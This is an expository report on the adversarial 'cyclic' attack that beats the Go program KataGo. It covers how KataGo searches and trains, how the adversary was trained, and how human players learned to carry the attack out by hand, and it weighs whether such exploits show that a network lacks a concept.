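# What an exploit shows about an AI's concepts when a person can carry it out by hand

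## The two kinds of exploit and the question they raise

In computer security and AI research, an exploit is a repeatable way of making a system fail. Some exploits against neural networks require a computer during the attack, because they depend on exact moves or on changes to an input that are too fine for anyone to work out by hand. A person can learn others and then use them without a computer.

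The best-known exploit that people can carry out by hand works against programs that play the board game Go. In 2022 researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. One of them then studied the trained program's games, learned its method and beat KataGo without a computer's help. Some commentators concluded that KataGo had never grasped something basic about Go. Others dispute that inference, and the disagreement is over details of the game and of how such programs play it.

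### Stones, liberties and rings

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines, not diagonally, form a connected chain (MIT course slides, 2019). An empty crossing next to a chain is a liberty. A lone stone in open space has four liberties. In a longer chain, an empty crossing that touches two stones still counts as one liberty. When the opponent fills a chain's last liberty, the whole chain comes off the board. At the end, each player scores a point for every crossing they occupy or surround, so a large late capture usually decides the game.

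Players also use the word "group" for stones that are connected or that work together closely enough to survive or be captured together. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, known as eyes, is alive because the opponent places one stone at a time and so can't fill both spaces at once, as Cohen explains in *The weakness of AI Go programs*. A group is dead if it can't escape capture however well its owner plays, even if the capturing moves are never played and its stones stay on the board until the end.

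Sometimes two neighbouring groups of opposite colours both lack two eyes, and each can survive only by capturing the other. This is a capturing race, and in simple cases counting liberties predicts the winner. With four liberties each, whoever moves first wins. With five against four, the group with five wins even if the other side starts. A player who gets the count wrong may keep playing elsewhere until it is too late to save an important group.

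A cyclic group is a connected set of stones that forms a large ring around other stones. Small rings appear in every game, since a ring around one empty point is an eye. Large ones are rare. In a comment on an early 2023 forum post, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's creator David Wu guessed that large rings whose safety is in any doubt arise naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. The ordinary rules still apply to them. If the opponent seals off a ring from the outside and it lacks two eyes, it can live only by capturing stones, and often the only ones it can capture are those it encloses.

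### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. Given a board position, the network outputs a probability for each possible next move (the policy) and an estimate of who will win (the value). KataGo can also play from the policy alone, without search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates that it then plays at about the level of a top-100 European player.

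The search grows a tree of possible continuations. Each pass starts from the current position, walks down through moves already in the tree and adds one new position at the end, which the network evaluates. At every fork on the player's own turn, the walk takes the move *c* that scores highest on a formula set out by Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*:

V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c))

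Here V(c) is the average value of the positions searched so far beyond that move, P(c) is the probability the policy gave it, N(c) is the number of passes that have gone through it, and N is the total for all the alternatives together. The first term is larger for moves that have turned out well. The second is larger for moves that the policy rates highly and the search has rarely tried. If N is 100 and the policy gives a move a probability of 0.2, the second term adds 2.2 to the move's score when the search has never tried it, but only about 0.1 when 20 of the 100 passes have gone through it. After the last pass, KataGo picks, with a little randomness, from the moves that the most passes went through.

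The number of positions the program examines this way before each move is called its number of visits. More visits mean stronger play, and a few thousand already put KataGo well above the best human players. But the search seldom reaches the end of a game, so its result depends mostly on the network's estimates of unfinished positions. If the network overrates a group now, it will probably still overrate it a few moves later, and averaging those estimates won't remove the mistake until some lines of the search reach the capture.

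KataGo starts from random play and learns from games against itself (self-play), with no human games or strategy to copy. Training pushes the policy towards the moves that the search favoured and the value towards the actual result of each game. A better network improves the search, which then provides better targets for the network. Wu's main training run lasted 19 days and produced about 4.2 million games. Wu also trained the network to predict which player would end up owning each point on the board, because a win or loss alone gives little information about which region the network misjudged.

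Self-play limits the network's training data to positions from its own games, in which both players share the same habits. If neither player tends to build large rings, the data will contain very few.

### The cyclic attack on the board

An adversarial policy is a way of playing that is trained to make one particular opponent fail and is not strong in general. To get one, Wang and colleagues froze KataGo, which they call the victim, and trained a second program, the adversary, on games against it. When looking ahead, the adversary could query KataGo's network for the moves KataGo was likely to play, but it had no access to the network's weights and could only make legal moves. It started against weak early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

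The first trick this training produced was to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under computer scoring rules. The team blocked that trick with a hand-written rule and trained again, and the second round produced the cyclic attack. The resulting adversary loses to human amateurs, even though it defeats KataGo, which beats professionals.

As a person plays it, the attack has three steps:

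1. Set up a small group inside the victim's area and let the victim surround it, so that the surrounding stones join into a ring.
2. Surround the ring from the outside.
3. Make the capture of the ring certain before the victim defends it.

Throughout, the attacker also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game. The inside group can be weak. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* recommends one with barely enough room to live. In the position Cohen discusses, the inside group and the ring have one eye each. The adversary program typically uses a small square group that any experienced player would consider dead. The program does need space, however, and wins only on boards of at least 12 by 12, the sizes on which it builds the ring.

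*Game analysis*, published by FAR AI, the non-profit where several of the researchers worked, follows one game. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opened with odd, inferior moves, and by move 9 KataGo put its chances of winning above 90%, an estimate a strong human would have found reasonable. At move 20 the adversary began its square group in one quarter of the board. Elsewhere it played close to the edges and left the centre to KataGo. The analysts suspect that this helped later, since KataGo often leaves moves unanswered in areas where it is already strong.

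At move 74 the adversary started using the "dead" stones. Over more than a hundred moves, it drew KataGo's stones in the top left into a ring and gradually closed a second line around them. Until move 189 KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. Someone with a few months' experience might have found the saving moves, but KataGo played elsewhere. After move 189 the ring could not be saved, and the adversary won by 83.5 points after another 109 moves.

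Wang and colleagues found that KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and then collapses, often a single move before the capture. In some games it fluctuates first. In another game that FAR AI describes, with KataGo at 4,096 visits, the estimate was 91% at move 248, below 1% at move 250 and back above 99% at move 254. It dropped and recovered once more before the adversary captured the ring at move 273.

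The timing matters because search can detect a capture only a move or two away. In a sample of games that the adversary won against KataGo at 1,600 visits, KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of about six moves before the capture. In wins by a further-trained adversary against KataGo at 10 million visits, the average was about eight. The adversary had apparently learned to make the capture unavoidable further in advance.

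### A change that no one can see

Image classifiers, networks that assign a label to a picture, have a very different weakness. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard case, in which adding static too faint for anyone to notice makes the classifier label an image wrongly. Although the static looks random, a computer has calculated it so that many tiny changes to the pixels together push the network towards a wrong answer. This is an adversarial perturbation, a small, computed change to an input that makes a network give a wrong output.

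A person who understands the method still can't carry it out by eye. They would need to know how much to change each pixel in that particular picture and have a way to make those changes. By contrast, a Go player who has learned the cyclic attack can use it in a new game and adapt to moves nobody has seen before.

A human-executable exploit is a way to make a system fail that a person can learn and carry out without a computer's help. Cohen uses nearly the same phrase for the attacks on Go programs. A machine-precision exploit works only if a computer calculates the exact moves or input changes. Machine-precision exploits exist for games as well as pictures. Wang and colleagues describe work from 2022 in which Lan and colleagues had a computer choose two extra moves to add to a Go position. KataGo then played badly when running with fewer than 50 visits, although the extra moves barely changed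 its estimate of the position at 800 visits. A player who can't calculate which two moves to add gains little from knowing that such a pair exists.

### Finding, understanding and carrying out

An exploit is human-executable if a person can carry it out, regardless of who found it or how well anyone understands it. Headlines about a human beating the machine tend to conflate these three things.

A computer did most of the searching for the Go exploit. Training the cyclic adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo itself, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier use of the weakness, although players had been using KataGo since 2019. But people helped. Gleave told the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who quotes the message in *David beats Go-liath*, that the team had first built by hand a board position that KataGo completely misjudged, and that finding an attack after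 that "wasn't that hard". Under the forum post, one commenter thought it misleading to credit humans with the win when a computer had used so much computation to find the strategy. The post's author replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and that the result still belongs to whoever played the game.

An exploit can work well before people understand it. Early in its training, the adversary was already winning games against a weak version of KataGo, but the team's Go expert could find no consistent strategy in them. Later it settled on trapping large groups that were short of liberties, with many threatened stones around them, before turning mainly to rings. So for a while the adversary had working exploits that nobody could have taught to a person. There may be many more such exploits. In a 2026 interview with Lantz in *go lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse said that the ring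 attack became famous because it was so easy to understand, and that he expected KataGo also misjudges many patterns that are harder to grasp.

Even a player who has instructions for an exploit may not know why it works. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* gives clear instructions for beating KataGo, but its author admits to having no precise theory of what goes wrong inside the network. The post also warns that most readers probably couldn't follow the instructions successfully, because closing the second encirclement while holding the rest of the board takes strong ordinary Go. This report uses the term "human transfer" for a person learning an exploit, often one that a machine found, and reproducing it. An expert amateur did this with the cyclic attack, learning it from the adversary's game records.

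People began talking about concepts because humans could learn the Go attack and carry it out by hand. The forum poster had been certain that Go programs would robustly learn concepts as basic as liberties and living and dead groups, but decided after the attack that KataGo had learned "something pretty similar" that broke under pressure. Marcus took the defeat as a reminder that deep learning does not guarantee conceptual depth. Cohen sees the human-executable exploits as bad cases of a systemic limitation in how the programs work. None of the three draws the full contrast between the Go attack and computed static. The disputed inference is that if a person can learn an exploit and carry it out by hand, the system lacks a real concept of whatever it is getting wrong, whereas if the exploit works only when a computer calculates it, the failure is adversarial noise and has no bearing on what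 concepts the system has.

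## The theoretical case for and against the inference

### The argument in five steps

Written out in full, the inference from an exploit that people can carry out to a missing concept goes like this:

1. A person can hold only a compressed strategy in mind, and makes mistakes while carrying it out.
2. So an exploit that a person can carry out must work across a broad class of situations that someone can describe.
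3. So the victim makes a systematic error: its output is wrong over that whole class, not just at scattered points.
4. A system that had the relevant concept would not make a systematic error like that.
5. So the victim lacks the concept.

The companion claim about machine-precision exploits assumes that when only a computer can work out the attack, the wrong outputs lie at scattered points.

Step 1 comes from an exchange in the comments under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. The post's author argued that no player can memorise a dense tree of winning lines, so whatever a computer teaches a player has to be "compressed (that is, abstract)", and the player has to unpack it on many different boards. But the author was discussing who deserves credit for the win, and didn't go on to steps 4 and 5.

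Before the attack, Marcus had already wondered whether AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, understood the game deeply or relied partly on massive data. Afterwards he wrote that we can never be sure such systems will extend what they know to new circumstances. That claim is weaker than step 5, because a system could have a concept without anyone being sure that it does. His added remark about conceptual depth comes closer to step 5. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the paper on the attack, was more cautious. He told the Financial Times, in a comment Marcus quotes, that people had been "far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines". He was criticizing the observers, and his comment leaves open what KataGo has learned.

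Tseng, McLean and colleagues state the inference most directly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They tried three defences against ring attacks and trained new adversaries that beat all three. They write that Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes) that amateur humans easily learn". "Represent" normally refers to something inside a network, but their evidence is that the programs kept losing. Elsewhere they say only that what the programs learned doesn't appear to generalise smoothly from one ring attack to the next.

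### Three kinds of precision

Steps 1 and 2 depend on how much precision a person can manage. "Precision" here covers how much the attacker has to specify, how much error the attack tolerates, and how much skill it requires.

A colour picture 200 pixels wide and 200 high consists of 120,000 numbers, and a computed perturbation can change each of them by a different amount. The forum post's recipe for beating KataGo is a handful of short instructions. But even a short attack can be hard to carry out by hand. The attack by Lan and colleagues adds only two moves to a Go position. An empty board has 64,980 pairs of points, and anyone can remember one pair, but a player facing a new position needs to know which pair works there, and without a computer would need an enormous table. The relevant quantity is therefore how much the attacker has to specify over all the situations in which they want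 to use the exploit.

The ring attack tolerates errors. The post's author tells readers to ignore many of KataGo's threats, and not to worry if the capturing race looks lost when they count it out. Go moves are also easy to carry out exactly, because a stone goes on one of 361 crossings and a player can always place it on the one they chose. The errors that matter are therefore errors of judgement, whereas someone trying to paint a perturbation onto a photograph would also have to paint it accurately.

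Background skill is the easiest of the three to overlook. Wang and colleagues say human *experts* can understand their attack well enough to carry it out without algorithmic help. A person who doesn't know what an eye or a liberty is would need a long list of example positions instead of the recipe.

This matters for step 2, because whether a class of situations is "describable" depends on the describer's vocabulary. A human-executable exploit shows that the victim's failures match concepts people have. If the failures formed a large, coherent class that people had no words for, the exploit might look like noise and seem to need a computer. That is a problem for the companion claim, because an exploit may seem to need a computer only because people lack the words to describe the errors, even when the errors are as systematic as KataGo's errors about rings.

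Step 2 also fails for short, narrow exploits. A member of the team behind the ring attack pointed out in the same comments that people had previously beaten Go programs by finding a particular game the program lost and replaying the key parts. Programs also used to mishandle the Flying Dagger, a complicated opening sequence. A person can memorise such a game or opening, but either may show only that the program misjudges one line of play. Step 2 should therefore require that the exploit work from many starting positions against an opponent free to vary its moves, as the ring attack does.

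How easy an exploit is to carry out isn't a good measure of conceptual failure. The post's author imagines a computer discovering that two odd opening moves would give the chess champion Magnus Carlsen a stroke, after which he'd play at random. Anybody could use that trick, but it would reveal nothing about how well Carlsen understands chess.

### From systematic error to missing concept

For the ring attack, the weak point is step 4. Step 3 looks sound because Wu found that KataGo misjudged large rings across many positions and that the misjudgement went away when he edited the position to break the ring.

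Most English speakers stumble over the sentence "The key the guard the thief bribed lost opened the gate," even though it is grammatical and means that the thief bribed the guard, the guard lost the key, and the key opened the gate. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses a similar sentence to show that people can know the grammar and still fail because they run out of working memory. Such sentences meet the first three conditions of the argument, since anyone can learn to produce them, they form a class that is easy to describe, and listeners go wrong across the whole class. Yet it would be odd to conclude that English speakers have no concept of a relative clause.

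A systematic error shows that an AI lacks a concept only if nothing else explains the error. That is an empirical claim, and establishing it requires ruling out limits on memory, time or search, as well as interference from another part of the system. The fact that a person carried out the attack does not support that claim.

It is also unclear which concept KataGo is supposed to lack. The forum poster mentions liberties and living and dead groups, while Tseng and colleagues mention cyclic shapes. Wu points out that KataGo solves other life-and-death problems in which the liberties lie inside a group, as long as no large ring is present, so saying that it has no concept of liberties would overstate the case. It is much safer to conclude that KataGo can't reliably judge large rings, though that is a much less striking conclusion.

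"Concept" itself can mean at least three things, and each leads to a different prediction about a ring that is running out of liberties.

| Sense | A system has the concept if | Prediction for KataGo if it has the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | It gives right answers across the concept's whole range | It defends the ring in time |
| Representational | Information about the concept is readable inside the network | A simple program reading the network's internal activity can tell that the ring is in danger, even if KataGo plays elsewhere |
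| Causal | That information drives the output | Changing the information inside the network changes KataGo's move or its estimate of who is winning |

If "concept" is used in the behavioural sense, step 4 is true more or less by definition. KataGo fails to defend large rings, so it lacks any concept whose range includes them. But step 5 then adds almost nothing to the observation that KataGo misplays rings. The contrast between the two kinds of exploit also disappears. A picture of a cat with faint static added is still a picture of a cat, so a classifier that misclassifies it has also failed within the range of "cat". Someone who wants to keep the contrast has to allow a concept some scattered exceptions and then say how many are too many.

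Losing games can't settle whether KataGo has a concept in the representational sense. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) formalises the reason by describing a system in terms of which inputs it can tell apart. The system must respond in the same way to inputs that look identical to it, but it may also register a difference and do nothing with it. Mahran concludes that behavioural tests can show that a model draws a distinction, but can't show that it lacks one unless the model cooperates. The paper is mainly concerned with models that hide their abilities. Nobody suspects KataGo of that, but a system that hides nothing can also draw a distinction without using it.

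The representational sense can also be too easy to satisfy. KataGo's network receives the location of every stone, so a sufficiently powerful program could work out the state of the ring from the input alone. Mahran makes the related point that a system that copies its input distinguishes every input from every other, regardless of what it understands. "Readable" therefore means little unless the program doing the reading is too simple to work out the answer itself.

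The causal sense is closest to what people seem to mean when they say that KataGo doesn't "get" rings. It also allows a mixed answer, since information about liberties could drive KataGo's moves in ordinary positions but not when a chain closes into a large loop. But a bad move doesn't prove that the information had no effect, because a correct signal about the ring might reach the output and be outweighed by a stronger signal from elsewhere in the network.

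### Whether a person would have done better

Tseng and colleagues offer a way to compare programs with people that avoids the word "concept". They define a system as human-robust in an environment if there is no point at which an all-knowing observer could hand some of its decisions to an ordinarily skilled person who, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do substantially better. Each condition is there for a reason:

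- The person has ordinary skill in the field, an idea that comes from patent law. Choosing a different group gives a stricter or looser standard, from amateur to world champion.
- An all-knowing observer picks the moments at which the person takes over. If the person had to pick them without hindsight, they would need to foresee the system's mistakes or outplay it everywhere. A person with hindsight would have seen how the bad moves turned out, which makes the job too easy.
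- The better result has to be intentional. Some Go beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead. This wastes moves but can remove stones that an adversary was going to use later. Beginners lose that accidental protection as they improve, so Tseng and colleagues don't count it.
- The person has to succeed consistently, because a coin flip would sometimes find the right move too.
- "Substantially better" depends on the field. In Go the clearest standard is a win in place of a loss. A stricter one would also count an improvement of more than, say, five points.
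- The environment has limits. For Go, it contains the opponents that somebody could train with a reasonable amount of computation and with the ability to query the victim's network. Without such limits no program could pass, since one can imagine an all-powerful opponent that crushes the program but resigns as soon as it detects a human.

None of the defended Go programs met even the weakest version of this standard. According to Tseng and colleagues, an amateur can defend against the attacks virtually every time. Against a ring attack, the amateur captures the stones inside the ring before the ring is captured. This is easy because the inner stones have few liberties and can't gain more. Wu similarly acknowledged to Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

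Human-robustness is separate from human-executability because it concerns whether a person could have avoided the failure, not whether a person can cause it. Tseng and colleagues say that image classifiers fooled by tiny perturbations are probably not human-robust either, since people would probably still label the altered pictures correctly. No person could calculate those perturbations, though. Human-robustness therefore puts KataGo's ring problem and the classifiers' perturbation problem in the same category, although the disputed inference treats them as opposites. It also depends only on outcomes, so a system could fail the standard because it ran short of time, even if it had every concept it needed.

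The same paper defines two further measures, both based on computation. Training-compute robustness is the least computation needed to train an adversary that beats the system at a chosen rate. Inference-compute robustness is how quickly the system's results against an adversary improve as the system gets more computation per move. The second measure is directly relevant to whether KataGo's failure comes from a lack of time or from a deeper problem.

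### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when it has to use that knowledge. Firestone argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected this distinction, and uses examples from research on children and animals to show how the distinction is useful.

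Babies seem to expect unsupported things to fall, because they stare longer at objects that float without support when researchers show them puppet shows. Their clumsiness hides this expectation when they drop their toys as if they didn't expect them to fall. Distinguishing between having an ability and being able to show it can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which made it more reasonable to conclude that he lacked the capacity for it.

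Firestone recommends making comparisons between people and machines fair by giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or adapting the task to each. For KataGo, the obvious limit to relax is the amount of search, but a shortage of search explains at most part of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues report that the original ring adversary won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million, so KataGo still lost most games with more than 2,400 times as much search. The later, defended programs also needed more search to beat their strongest adversaries than to beat copies of themselves.

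A defender of KataGo could reply that it should be given even more search. One commenter under the forum post noted that this kind of search is supposed to find the best move if it runs long enough. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. If ideal conditions include unlimited search, KataGo is competent at everything in Go, but so is a program with the same search and a worthless network. The reply therefore works only if there is some limit on how ideal the conditions can be.

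Their paper does suggest better places to look. They criticise the habit of treating every failure as a sign of missing competence, and describe three kinds of obstacle that could be responsible instead. A test may also require a skill unrelated to the ability in question. The system may have too little computation available when it answers. Or another mechanism may interfere with one that works. They illustrate interference with small networks trained to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. A network could form a general method for these sums and still get new ones wrong, because memorised answers interfered until further training removed them. Something similar could happen in KataGo, with a cruder assessment of the ring overriding a correct one, and game results alone couldn't reveal that.

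Millière and Rathkopf also warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", which means dismissing an ability because the machine's method differs from the human one. A network that adds by a procedure unlike ours can still add, provided the procedure is general. A giant table of memorised sums doesn't qualify, because it is useless for new ones. This standard is fair to machines, but KataGo's method for handling rings doesn't meet it, because the method breaks down on a kind of chain to which the ordinary rules apply.

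Firestone also discusses image classifiers, many of which label a cat-shaped object with elephant skin as an elephant, whereas people see a cat. When researchers trained networks on pictures whose texture gave no clue to the answer, the networks learned to go by shape. Firestone concludes that classifiers could have used shape all along, but their training never required it. The same may be true of KataGo, whose training games contained very few threatened rings. But the retraining result shows only that a network of that kind can acquire the concept, not that it had the concept before the extra training.

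Sometimes a machine's failure remains after other explanations have been ruled out. Kim, Ricci and Serre, whose work Firestone describes, trained nine image networks on simple drawings of shapes. The networks learned to tell whether one shape enclosed another but stayed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such same-different problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. Limited visual acuity didn't cause the failure, people and machines had the same answer options, and ducklings can do similar tasks. Firestone takes this as good evidence of a real gap between people and machines, though the gap may be specific to those networks. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) reports that feedback connections, which earlier work had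 suggested were necessary for this sort of visual reasoning, might not be.

Step 4 can therefore survive the objection about performance, but only after the kind of work that Firestone describes. The human side of the comparison needs the same scrutiny. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Buckner, 2019) uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring machines against an inflated picture of human ability. People fail systematically too, and we don't usually conclude that a person who falls for a visual illusion about length has no concept of length.

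### A different concept that nearly coincides

One could also resist step 5 by saying that KataGo has a concept that differs from ours. The standard illustration is a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein's remarks about following rules. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies this puzzle to language models.

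Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57, and define a function called "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57  
x quus y = 5, otherwise

A person asked for 68 plus 57 says 125. But every sum they have done before fits another function, quus, as well as it fits plus, and quus gives 5 for these numbers. Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about the person's past makes it true that they meant plus.

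A similar case is easy to build for Go. A rule that gives the correct number of liberties for ordinary chains but the wrong number for large rings would fit nearly all of KataGo's training games. If KataGo learned that rule, it may be applying its own concept perfectly, and step 5 should be limited to the claim that KataGo lacks the human concept.

One answer is that Go has an external standard. A chain with no liberties comes off the board, however a player counted them, so KataGo's judgements about rings are wrong, not merely different. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) responds similarly to Kripke's puzzle about language, by appealing to the norms that govern what words mean. Kripke's own answer, as Barman and colleagues report it, is that the correct way to extend a rule is the one that survives a community's practice of correction. KataGo received a similar kind of correction in training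 from the real outcome of each game, but only for positions that came up. It remains open whether KataGo is correctly applying a wrong rule or misapplying the right one.

Further testing doesn't fully settle that. Researchers can set up any ring and see what KataGo does, instead of relying on its past games. But the sceptic can still ask, as Barman and colleagues point out for dispositions generally, how anyone knows that the system is disposed to follow plus and not quus. A faulty attempt at counting liberties can produce the same outputs as a flawless use of some other rule.

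Barman and colleagues suggest examining how a system fails. A system that has learned a rule should extend it to new cases, or at worst decline gradually as it reaches the limits of its memory or numerical precision. The models they tested on addition were nearly perfect on numbers of the lengths used in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Six remedies from earlier research helped to varying degrees but didn't remove the collapse. A similar test for KataGo would be whether its judgement worsens steadily as rings grow or fails suddenly at a certain size. Even a sudden failure would be ambiguous, however, because a pocket calculator with an eight-digit display fails abruptly when the answer has nine digits, even though it is performing addition on shorter numbers.

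A rule can also fit behaviour without producing it. *Pragmatist Intelligence* (2024) gives the example of a visitor who is silent in a cemetery. The silence fits a rule about showing reverence, but the visitor may just have a sore throat. Similarly, a formula that reproduced all of KataGo's mistakes about rings would describe them well, but showing that KataGo computes anything like it would take evidence from inside the network. If "concept" has only its behavioural sense, the choice between "no concept of liberties" and "a slightly different concept" is largely a choice of words. The causal sense makes it a question researchers could investigate.

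### Whether the case counts against natural abstractions

The forum discussion centred on the natural abstraction hypothesis. This is roughly the idea that some ways of dividing up the world are so useful that very different learners will arrive at them independently. It matters to people who hope that AI systems will end up with concepts humans can recognise. Liberties seem like an ideal candidate for such a concept, since Go has simple rules and few basic concepts. The post's author therefore took KataGo's failure as evidence against the hypothesis.

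A commenter in *natural abstractions are real, but finding them is hard*, a thread under the same post, made the case more precisely. On one version of the hypothesis, natural abstractions are attractors. There may be endless concepts that differ very slightly from "tree", but a learner that gets close to "tree" should end up with "tree" itself. KataGo seems instead to have learned a concept "arbitrarily close to, and yet distinct from" the concept of liberties. The two agree almost everywhere in normal play, but an adversary can amplify the difference until a far weaker player wins. The commenter called this a "pretty big strike" against the hypothesis.

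Others in the thread thought the damage was limited. One described two simple ways to count liberties that differ only on rings, and argued that normal games contain so little evidence to distinguish them that a slight difference in how easy they are to learn could determine which one a network learns. Another accepted that the case weakens the idea of automatic convergence, but said that KataGo had "almost learned" the natural abstraction and that making the network more robust would probably bring it closer. That commenter later became less certain.

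A third response counts the exploit as evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis. People can understand the adversary's method in terms of living groups and capturing races, when it might have been a series of odd moves in which no one could find a strategy. One commenter saw this as another case of natural abstraction, on the much smaller subject of KataGo's mistakes. The response has some merit, because a method that people can understand this way suggests that the human concepts pick out real structure in the game. But the hypothesis is about what learners converge on, and KataGo's failure to converge doesn't support it.

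Wu set up ring positions for Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, three other programs trained in broadly the same way as KataGo, and all of them badly misjudged the rings. So these programs did converge, apparently on the same wrong idea. But their shared training method and network type could explain the agreement without natural abstractions.

The case is fairly strong evidence against the claim that any capable learner must arrive at the human concept. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that learners will do so given varied enough experience, because KataGo had so little experience of large rings. The post points out that the hypothesis remains reasonably plausible if KataGo almost has the right concepts and some extra training fixes one or two faults, but becomes doubtful if each repair leaves room for another exploit.

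### Preparing against a chess champion

The post author's comparison with chess preparation can also be used to defend KataGo. If a challenger beat Carlsen with a computer-found refutation of an opening he likes, nobody would say that Carlsen lacked a concept of chess. Perhaps KataGo's defeat can also be explained by the challenger's preparation.

Carlsen surely has flaws, but the author expects that only a player near his level could exploit any comprehensible pattern in his play. The ring adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs. KataGo's mistake therefore involves something that much weaker players get right, unlike a subtle error in the opening. This is probably the best informal argument that the ring attack reveals something more basic than a gap in preparation.

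But no one has searched a grandmaster's play for weaknesses the way the adversary's training searched KataGo's. One commenter imagined doing so by querying a simulated Carlsen millions of times. Until someone tries this, the claim that it would find nothing a weak player could use is a guess. Carlsen could also adapt. Another commenter expected him to have an answer ready if he kept playing the opening, and any strong player would study a shocking loss before the next game. The ring attack looks damning partly because it works repeatedly, and it can do so because KataGo's network doesn't change between games unless someone retrains it.

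## People who learned to beat Go programs by hand

The evidence that a person can exploit KataGo comes from a fairly small number of games played by hand. People learned the attacks from thousands of games that trained programs had already played.

### The programs that people copied

Wang and colleagues trained their first adversary with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It learned to secure one corner, leave weak stones scattered over the rest of the board and wait for KataGo to pass. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. Two human players would agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them. Under the computer scoring rules, which KataGo had also trained with, the stones stay on the board and KataGo gets no points for the empty areas around them. In 250 games against KataGo without search, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move before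 passing, KataGo predicted on average that it would win by about 134 points, when it was one move away from losing by about 86.

The team stopped this with a hand-written rule that lets KataGo pass only when every legal move it has left lies inside territory that no attack could take away. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games, and KataGo played ordinary Go about as well as before. A small amount of search also protected KataGo without the rule. With 16 visits per move, KataGo rarely lost to the adversary, and with 32 it stopped losing.

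The ring adversary took more than 100 times as much computation to train, at 2,223 GPU-days. A GPU-day is the work that one graphics processor of a standard type does in a day. By the end of training, the adversary was playing the newest KataGo network at 131,072 visits per move. Its win rate against that network, without the passing rule, fell from 97% at 4,096 visits to 82% at 1 million and 72% at 10 million. The last two figures come from 50 games each.

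At 10 million visits, even a high-end home computer takes more than an hour per move. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits, each the last point at which it could still have won, and let it search for a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five.

The same adversary is bad at Go. Tony Wang, a co-author and novice player, beat it twice, by 65.5 and 36.5 points, and beat the passing adversary twice by more than 250 points, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. The team also let the public play the ring adversary for a month on KGS, an online Go server, which ranked it at about 17 kyu, a novice level, after more than 2,300 games. Kyu ranks count down from about 30 for beginners to 1, and amateur dan ranks then count up to 9. One flaw in these tests is that the adversary chose its moves as if its human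 opponents would play like KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that this changed the results much, because the adversary also does badly against KataGo networks other than the ones it trained on.

Some details of how the adversary won suggest that its attack didn't depend on exact calculation. It searched 600 visits per move, and more search didn't help it. Its search also predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo didn't search, which was wrong in most of the games that mattered. This error sometimes made the adversary lose. The team's Go expert studied ten of its losses and found that in four it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but let KataGo save the ring. A person would probably have captured it.

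### What players already knew

KataGo's creator, Wu, had known about the weakness for some time. He wrote in RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that the problem with rings was first found "in like 2020 or 2021". Wang and colleagues hadn't heard of it when they trained their adversary.

People found that KataGo misjudges rings, but knowing this isn't enough to win, because threatened rings hardly ever come up. A player also needs a reliable way to get KataGo to build a ring, let enemy stones surround it and then ignore the danger. A computer adversary found that method, and players could learn it from its game records.

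Another poster in the thread said that a 5-kyu player had reported exploiting the weakness successfully two months before Pelrine's games made the news. A 5-kyu player is a decent club player, far weaker than an expert like Pelrine. If the report is right, the attack needs less skill than the forum recipe's author believed. But the account is second-hand and concerns only one player, who may have learned the method from the adversary's games.

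### Kellin Pelrine's games

The expert was Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur and a co-author of the paper on the attack. Pelrine played most of the games on KGS against JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo that was unconnected to the research team and was the strongest bot on the server at the time. Pelrine won 14 games out of 15. The ring attack also worked in the remaining game, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also beat the bot in games where it started with three, five and nine handicap stones on the board. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with a nine-stone handicap would win practically every game against any opponent, human or machine.

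Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits per move, and he won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. In the 100,000-visit game, KataGo used a new network that Wu had trained for a tournament. This network was probably at least as strong as the one the adversary had trained against.

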